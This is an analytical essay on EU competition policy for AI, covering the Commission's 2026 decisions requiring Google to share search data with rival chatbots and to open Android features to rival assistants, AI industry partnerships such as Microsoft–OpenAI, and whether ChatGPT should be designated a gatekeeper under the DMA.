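On 16 July 2026 the European Commission set out in detail what Google must do. Its *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) announced that Google must start sharing data in January 2027 and that chatbots with search functions qualify to receive it. Google had argued that chatbots are virtual assistants, not search engines. The Commission answered that their search component crawls, indexes and ranks pages as any search engine does.

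| | Google's earlier offer | The July 2026 decision |
|---|---|---|
| AI chatbots | Excluded | Eligible if they offer search |
| Age of the data | 4.5 months on average | As little as seven days |
| Length of access | Up to three years | Up to five years |
| Price | €1.50 to €9 per thousand queries | Cost of sharing plus a reasonable return |
| Main privacy filter | At least 30 signed-in users worldwide must have typed the same query | Google removes identifiers and rare terms, and places each user in a group of at least 1,000 |

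The data Google has to share covers what people typed, which results they saw, where those results ranked and what users clicked on. Google does not have to share its algorithms, its users' account details or their search histories. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* lists the conditions for recipients. A company needs at least 50,000 average monthly users in the EU and must have offered search there for two years or, if it is younger than that, have raised more than €50 million. An independent auditor has to approve its safeguards before it receives the data. These conditions protect users but exclude the smallest start-ups.

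Under the pricing rule, recipients pay roughly what it costs Google to share the data, not what the data is worth to them. The rule follows from the idea that data is non-rival. The case for a low price is stronger here than for copyrighted works, because Google collects clicks as a by-product of a search service it would run anyway, while a newspaper may need licence income to pay for its reporting. The Commission allows a higher price if Google shows that its own use of the data does not cover the cost of collecting it.

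Recipients may use the data only to improve search. They may not train general-purpose AI models on it or use it to copy Google's results systematically. The decision therefore helps a rival chatbot find web pages, but it does not reduce any advantage that a company gains by training its models on its own users' activity.

A US court has ordered Google to share a much narrower set of search data, and the case is under appeal, according to Tech Policy Press' *Designing Europe's Search Data Sharing Rules for Competition in the AI Era*.

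### Privacy and diminishing returns

Rare queries are the most useful data for a small search engine, but also the most dangerous to share. Someone who searches for their own name together with an illness may reveal who they are. To prevent this, Google's earlier filter removed 90 to 100 percent of unique queries, including much of the data rivals wanted.

The Commission's method removes usernames, IP addresses and exact times so that a recipient cannot easily link one person's queries. It also leaves out very long queries and those with rare terms, such as full names, street addresses and passwords. Each user's combination of location, device type and language must match that of at least 999 others. Recipients must keep the data separate from other datasets and may not try to identify anyone.

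In April 2026 Google said that its security team had needed less than two hours to link queries back to named users under the Commission's proposed rules. The Commission revised and tested the measures before adopting them in July, and now describes the remaining risk as "insignificant". Google appealed in September, objecting to sharing search history "without sufficient anonymization" (quoted in Schwartz, *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data*, 2026). It has also asked the court to suspend the order, as The News International reported in *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026).

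The Commission's assurance rests partly on contracts and audits, which would not stop a hacker who stole the data from a recipient. The Commission plans to review the measures every two years and can reopen the decision if new tests expose a weakness, but neither step could retrieve data that had already leaked.

The number of critics in the public consultation is weak evidence either way. PPC Land reports that Google's parent company, Alphabet, contacted more than 60 outside parties about the consultation and that at least 30 of them then made submissions or approached the Commission. Alphabet confirmed that it had paid several respondents for taking part.

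Other critics doubt that the data would help much. The International Center for Law & Economics cites the UK competition authority's finding of "rapidly diminishing returns to scale" in search data, with the benefits concentrated in rare queries. Its *Proposed Measures for Google Search Data Sharing* (2026) also cites testimony from the US trial that attributed the remaining quality gap between Bing and Google to factors such as "better algorithms" rather than user data.

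Diminishing returns can also favour sharing, depending on where the curve flattens. In the earlier example, each rival learned from 85 searches instead of 5, while Google learned from 70 instead of 90. If the curve flattens somewhere between 5 and 70, rivals gain a lot and Google's users lose little, which would also address Martens's worry about one-sided sharing. If it flattens below 5, rivals gain almost nothing from the extra data.

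Whether control of data protects a large search engine probably depends on the query. Even a small search engine sees plenty of searches for the weather in Paris, but it may never have seen a question about an obscure machine part. The Commission therefore expects the data to be most valuable for infrequent queries. Its privacy filter also removes some of these, so the benefit depends on how many useful ones remain. Rivals can start to find out how much the data helps them in January 2027, unless the court suspends the order.

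## Should regulators restrict partnerships and vertical integration in AI?

A start-up with enough data still needs computing power and customers, and large technology firms control much of both. Because training costs are rising, Martens sees co-opetition agreements, in which competitors cooperate, as the only way for start-ups to stay at the frontier.

### Microsoft and OpenAI as partners and rivals

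The best-known example is the agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI, which Martens put at $13 billion in 2025. The two companies deal with each other in four ways:

- *Computing power.* Microsoft gives OpenAI access to its data centres, which OpenAI needs to train and run its models.
- *Models.* Here the companies compete. OpenAI sells ChatGPT to many of the people and businesses that Microsoft wants for its own assistant, Copilot.
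- *Reaching users.* Microsoft builds OpenAI's models into its office software and Bing, so OpenAI does not have to win those customers itself.
- *Revenue.* The companies bargain over how to divide what they earn together.

How a start-up and a cloud company divide the earnings from a partnership depends on what each could earn without the other. Suppose they can earn €10 billion together, while alone the start-up would earn €1 billion and the cloud company €3 billion. The partnership adds €6 billion. If they split that gain equally, the start-up ends up with €4 billion and the cloud company with €6 billion. If a second cloud company then offers the start-up a deal worth €3 billion, the gain from the original partnership shrinks to €4 billion, and each side gets €5 billion. A contract that stops the start-up from taking other offers is therefore worth €1 billion to the first cloud company,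 even if it makes nothing more efficient.

OpenAI has since found other partners. In January 2025 it announced Stargate, a data-centre project with Oracle worth $100 billion to $500 billion, which Martens read as an attempt to depend less on Microsoft. It added a partnership with Amazon in February 2026, according to *The DMA Meets the New Intermediaries*, a white paper from the International Center for Law & Economics. By July Microsoft had given up its exclusive access to OpenAI's models, Malik (2026) reported in *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset*.

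Microsoft and OpenAI remain closely tied. OpenAI plans to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud, according to 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026). Microsoft earned $24.1 billion from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, including a share of OpenAI's revenue, according to Prior (2026), in *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*. That averages about $6 billion a quarter, but Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, reports that Microsoft earned $10 billion from OpenAI in the next quarter, or 11 percent of its total revenue. Microsoft now depends on OpenAI for much of its AI revenue, according to Corden (2026), in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*.

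### Who gains from the deals?

In a December 2024 talk summarised by Markus' Academy, Martens said that partnerships between large firms and AI start-ups promote competition by letting the start-ups enter the market, but also strengthen the large firms' market power.

Later figures are consistent with both parts of that claim. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic held more than 84 percent of the global market for AI agents in May 2026, according to data cited by the French competition authority and reported by PPC Land. Two of the three are start-ups that grew with the help of such deals. But their new partners are also very large companies. Google plans to invest up to $40 billion in Anthropic, whose models compete with Google's Gemini. A firm has less reason to undercut a competitor's prices when it shares in that competitor's profits.

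Martens draws on the economist David Teece to explain why large firms combine so many stages of production. Firms can usually buy what they need from each other, but this becomes difficult when two inputs are worth far more together than apart and nobody can say in advance what each contributes. A chip designer might have to plan a processor around a model that does not exist yet, while the model's developer would have to build for a processor that nobody else sells. Once one of them had committed, the other could demand better terms. A firm that makes both the processor and the model avoids this dispute and can reuse its chips, data and engineers for other services.

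This is a good argument for designing chips and models together. The argument is weaker for ordinary computing time, which cloud companies sell every day. It also does not by itself justify exclusive contracts, since Microsoft and OpenAI have continued to trade on a very large scale since giving up exclusivity.

### What inquiries recommended and found

In 2024 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority accepted partnerships that still allow others to compete. It recommended against exclusive terms and *tying* (selling one product only to customers who also take another), and expected large firms not to favour their own models. The French authority wanted regulators to watch "models as a service", the cloud marketplaces where businesses rent access to AI models.

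Martens replied in his brief for Bruegel that these recommendations would not work without unbundling the technical layers of the services, and that authorities did not yet have a practical way to deal with exclusive deals. This goes too far for contracts, because a court can strike out an exclusive clause without changing any software. In August 2024 a US court ruled that Google had illegally protected its search monopoly through exclusive distribution agreements. But the ruling came late, after Google had already dominated search for years.

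Martens's remark that investigators had found no "smoking guns" still largely holds for partnerships with start-ups. The French authority accused no company of a breach in its opinion on AI agents of 17 July 2026. But the opinion is advisory and was not meant to judge whether anyone had broken the law, so it does not clear the deals either. In it, the authority asks regulators to be especially vigilant when large firms invest in or partner with developers of competing agents.

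Authorities have acted more firmly against integration within one company. In January 2026 Meta shut rival chatbots out of WhatsApp's interface for businesses, which left Meta AI as the only assistant there. Meta then offered access for a fee, but the European Commission found that the fee had the same practical effect as the ban. In June the Commission provisionally ordered Meta to restore access while it investigates whether the company broke the law.

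The next dispute may concern a deal between two GAMMANs. In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that Apple's next models would build on Gemini. In *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe*, the economist Fiona Scott Morton, Martens's colleague at Bruegel, calls for an investigation of the deal. She fears that rival assistants could lose access to iPhones as well as Android phones, though she notes that too little is public for outsiders to judge its effects. Martens predicted in 2024 that the giants might eventually have to collaborate. But Apple reportedly pays about $1 billion a year to use Google's technology, which looks more like a purchase than a way to share a cost that neither could bear alone.

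### Equal terms instead of fair shares

Martens finds no fair way to ration chips, and he does not regard them as an essential facility. He can hold the latter view while describing Nvidia's position as a near-monopoly, because a weaker product can still count as a reasonable alternative.

His objection applies mainly to a regulator deciding how many chips each developer should get. A regulator could instead require equal terms, and Bostoen and Krämer (2025) suggest a possible rule of this kind in *Is the DMA Ready for Agentic AI?*. The DMA already requires gatekeepers to give businesses fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory access to app stores, search engines and social networks, and legislators could extend this duty to cloud computing. A cloud company would still choose how many chips to buy and what to charge, but it could not give a developer worse terms because that developer competes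 with the company's own models.

In a shortage, the regulator would still have to decide whether the cloud company may serve its own models first, so the rule would reduce Martens's allocation problem but not solve it. The rule would also apply only to designated gatekeepers. In November 2025 the European Commission began investigating whether to designate Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure, but the list of gatekeeper services in its *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026), published in April, contained no cloud service.

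### The order to open Android

In 2024 Martens asked whether the DMA would force Google, Apple and Microsoft to let people replace the AI models in their operating systems. He warned that unbundling models from services would be technically complex and costly. On 16 July 2026 the European Commission partly answered his question by ordering Google to open Android to rival AI assistants. The Commission says 60 percent of EU users have an Android device.

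The order rests on Article 6(7) of the DMA. A gatekeeper must give other companies free access to the same hardware and software features that its own services use through the operating system. The European Commission lists 11 Android features that the order covers. Scott Morton groups them by what an assistant needs to do:

| Task | What Google reserved for itself | What rivals should be able to do |
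|---|---|---|
| Respond to the user | Opening when the user holds down the home button or says "Hey Google" | Open in the same way, with their own wake words |
| Understand the situation | Searching the data that apps store on the phone | Search the same data, even while Gemini does so |
| Act | Carrying out tasks inside other apps | Book a taxi or change a setting for the user |
| Run on the phone | Using Gemini Nano, a small model on the device | Use the phone's built-in models or install their own |

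The order does not let users replace the model inside Google's own services, such as Search. Letting them do so would be closer to the full unbundling Martens had in mind.

The Commission needed only about six months to write the order, so regulators have more practical means than Martens thought in 2024. Making the order work may take longer. Bostoen and Krämer predicted that opening a phone to other AI agents would be far more complex than opening it to other browser engines, because agents need deeper access and act on their own.

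Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) compares the final order with the April draft and finds that Google regained some control. Five of the most valuable features, including access to app data and control of other apps, are now open only to assistants certified by Google or a body it approves. One criterion is that an assistant must be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", which is harder for officials to check than whether a software interface works. Google may also suspend an assistant temporarily if it has consistent evidence of serious harm.

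One reason for caution is that an assistant that can read messages and operate a banking app could do a lot of damage. But Google has an obvious conflict of interest when it certifies its own competitors. In an earlier decision on Apple, the Commission refused to leave such choices to the gatekeeper.

The Commission expects users to start benefiting in July 2027. *Keeping the Gate* gives August 2027 as the main deadline and August 2028 as the deadline for wake words. Alphabet asked the EU's General Court to annul the order on 28 September 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. It is not yet clear whether rival assistants will work as well on Android as Gemini does.

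### Would free access stop firms from building large models?

Martens raised a different objection to Article 6(7) in 2025. Large firms can make up for reduced margins by bundling a model with something customers already want, as Meta does with advertising. If Article 6(7) forced them to offer each part separately and for free, they might stop earning enough to build the large models that smaller developers distil. Martens presented this as a risk to watch carefully, and he noted that the duty would not apply to smaller firms.

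Article 6(7) is narrower than this argument requires. Google has to share features of Android, but it does not have to give away the large Gemini models in its data centres. It can still install Gemini on phones and charge for a subscription. The exception is Gemini Nano, which Scott Morton identifies as one of the models Google would have to share. Rivals could then use a model Google paid to train, though their use would add little to Google's computing bill because Nano runs on the customer's phone.

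Google could still lose revenue if its assistant no longer had exclusive features. Suppose 100 people each pay €10 for an assistant, and 90 of them choose Google's because rivals work badly on their phones. Once rivals can use the same phone features, only 60 choose Google's. Its revenue falls from €900 to €600, while its rivals' revenue rises from €100 to €400. If a good model costs €700 to train, neither Google nor any rival can afford one, which is the outcome Martens fears. If it costs €350, Google can afford one and so can a single rival that wins the other 40 customers, so the market supports two good models instead of one.

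The effect therefore depends on how training costs compare with revenue. The bad outcome is less likely because the duty applies only in the EU, while developers recover their costs worldwide. OpenAI and Anthropic also build large models but are not gatekeepers, so Article 6(7) gives them access to Android without requiring them to open anything in return. That access could help them pay for their next models, which also makes the bad outcome less likely.

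A more immediate drawback of regulation is that it can delay new products. Martens suggested in 2024 that uncertainty about the DMA might explain why Apple had withheld some AI features from the EU. In June 2026 Apple blamed the DMA for delaying its new version of Siri there. Scott Morton expects Apple to give in eventually because it will not want to lose European customers to Android.

### Should ChatGPT become a gatekeeper?

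Martens also wondered whether OpenAI would become a gatekeeper itself. In 2024 ChatGPT had more than 100 million users, and he thought it was close to the DMA's thresholds. OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users worldwide in March 2026, but the Commission's list of seven gatekeepers and 23 services that April did not include it. To qualify, a service must be large enough and belong to one of the categories in the law. The Commission concluded that the DMA needed no amendment, and said it would assess whether some AI services count as "virtual assistants".

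Bostoen and Krämer think this category fits. Legislators wrote it with voice assistants in mind, but the definition covers software that processes "demands, tasks or questions". Meta, itself a gatekeeper, supported their project, as did Qualcomm and three regulators, but Bostoen and Krämer alone are responsible for its contents.

The more immediate danger they see is that the owner of an operating system could shut out other companies' agents, and the DMA already covers the main operating systems. They also see a danger that a dominant agent could later shut out shops and other services, for example by steering customers towards its owner's products. If the Commission designated such an agent as a virtual assistant, its owner could not rank its own services above others and would have to let users take their data elsewhere. They find larger gaps in the DMA further up the AI supply chain,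 since AI models are not a core platform service.

An experiment by the French authority suggests why steering could be hard to notice. In May 2026 it put 550 shopping questions to ChatGPT and Gemini and recorded which websites they visited and cited. When the authority asked for products, ChatGPT consulted Reddit for 87.4 percent of the questions but cited it in 1 percent of the answers. The authority warns that the results are not statistically significant. They show that an agent's citations can be a poor guide to its sources, but they do not show favouritism.

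The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) argues for restraint because network effects appear weaker in AI models than on older platforms, and partnerships have given newcomers the computing power they needed. It argues that OpenAI and Anthropic would have been much less likely to succeed if the large firms could easily carry their dominance into AI. In separate comments, ICLE cites Teece's idea that a young industry goes through a period before its main product designs settle. If the EU regulated today's chatbots as a fixed category, ICLE argues, developers might stop experimenting with other designs.

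The disagreement is narrower than it first appears, because ICLE objects to extending the DMA to newcomers but accepts that the law can deal with gatekeepers that build AI into their existing services. ICLE cites the Android proceedings as evidence that regulators are already addressing vertical integration.

The success of newcomers is good evidence that companies can enter the market, but weaker evidence that others can still grow. The French authority found that building an agent had become fairly easy, while reaching many users remained hard because Copilot, Gemini and Meta AI come with products that people already use. It suggested that the Commission consider bringing cloud marketplaces for AI models under the DMA. It also asked the industry to let users change agents "without any significant loss of information or functionality". If people could take years of conversations and preferences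 with them when they switched, even a very popular agent would have less power over shops and publishers, and the EU could more safely wait before regulating it.
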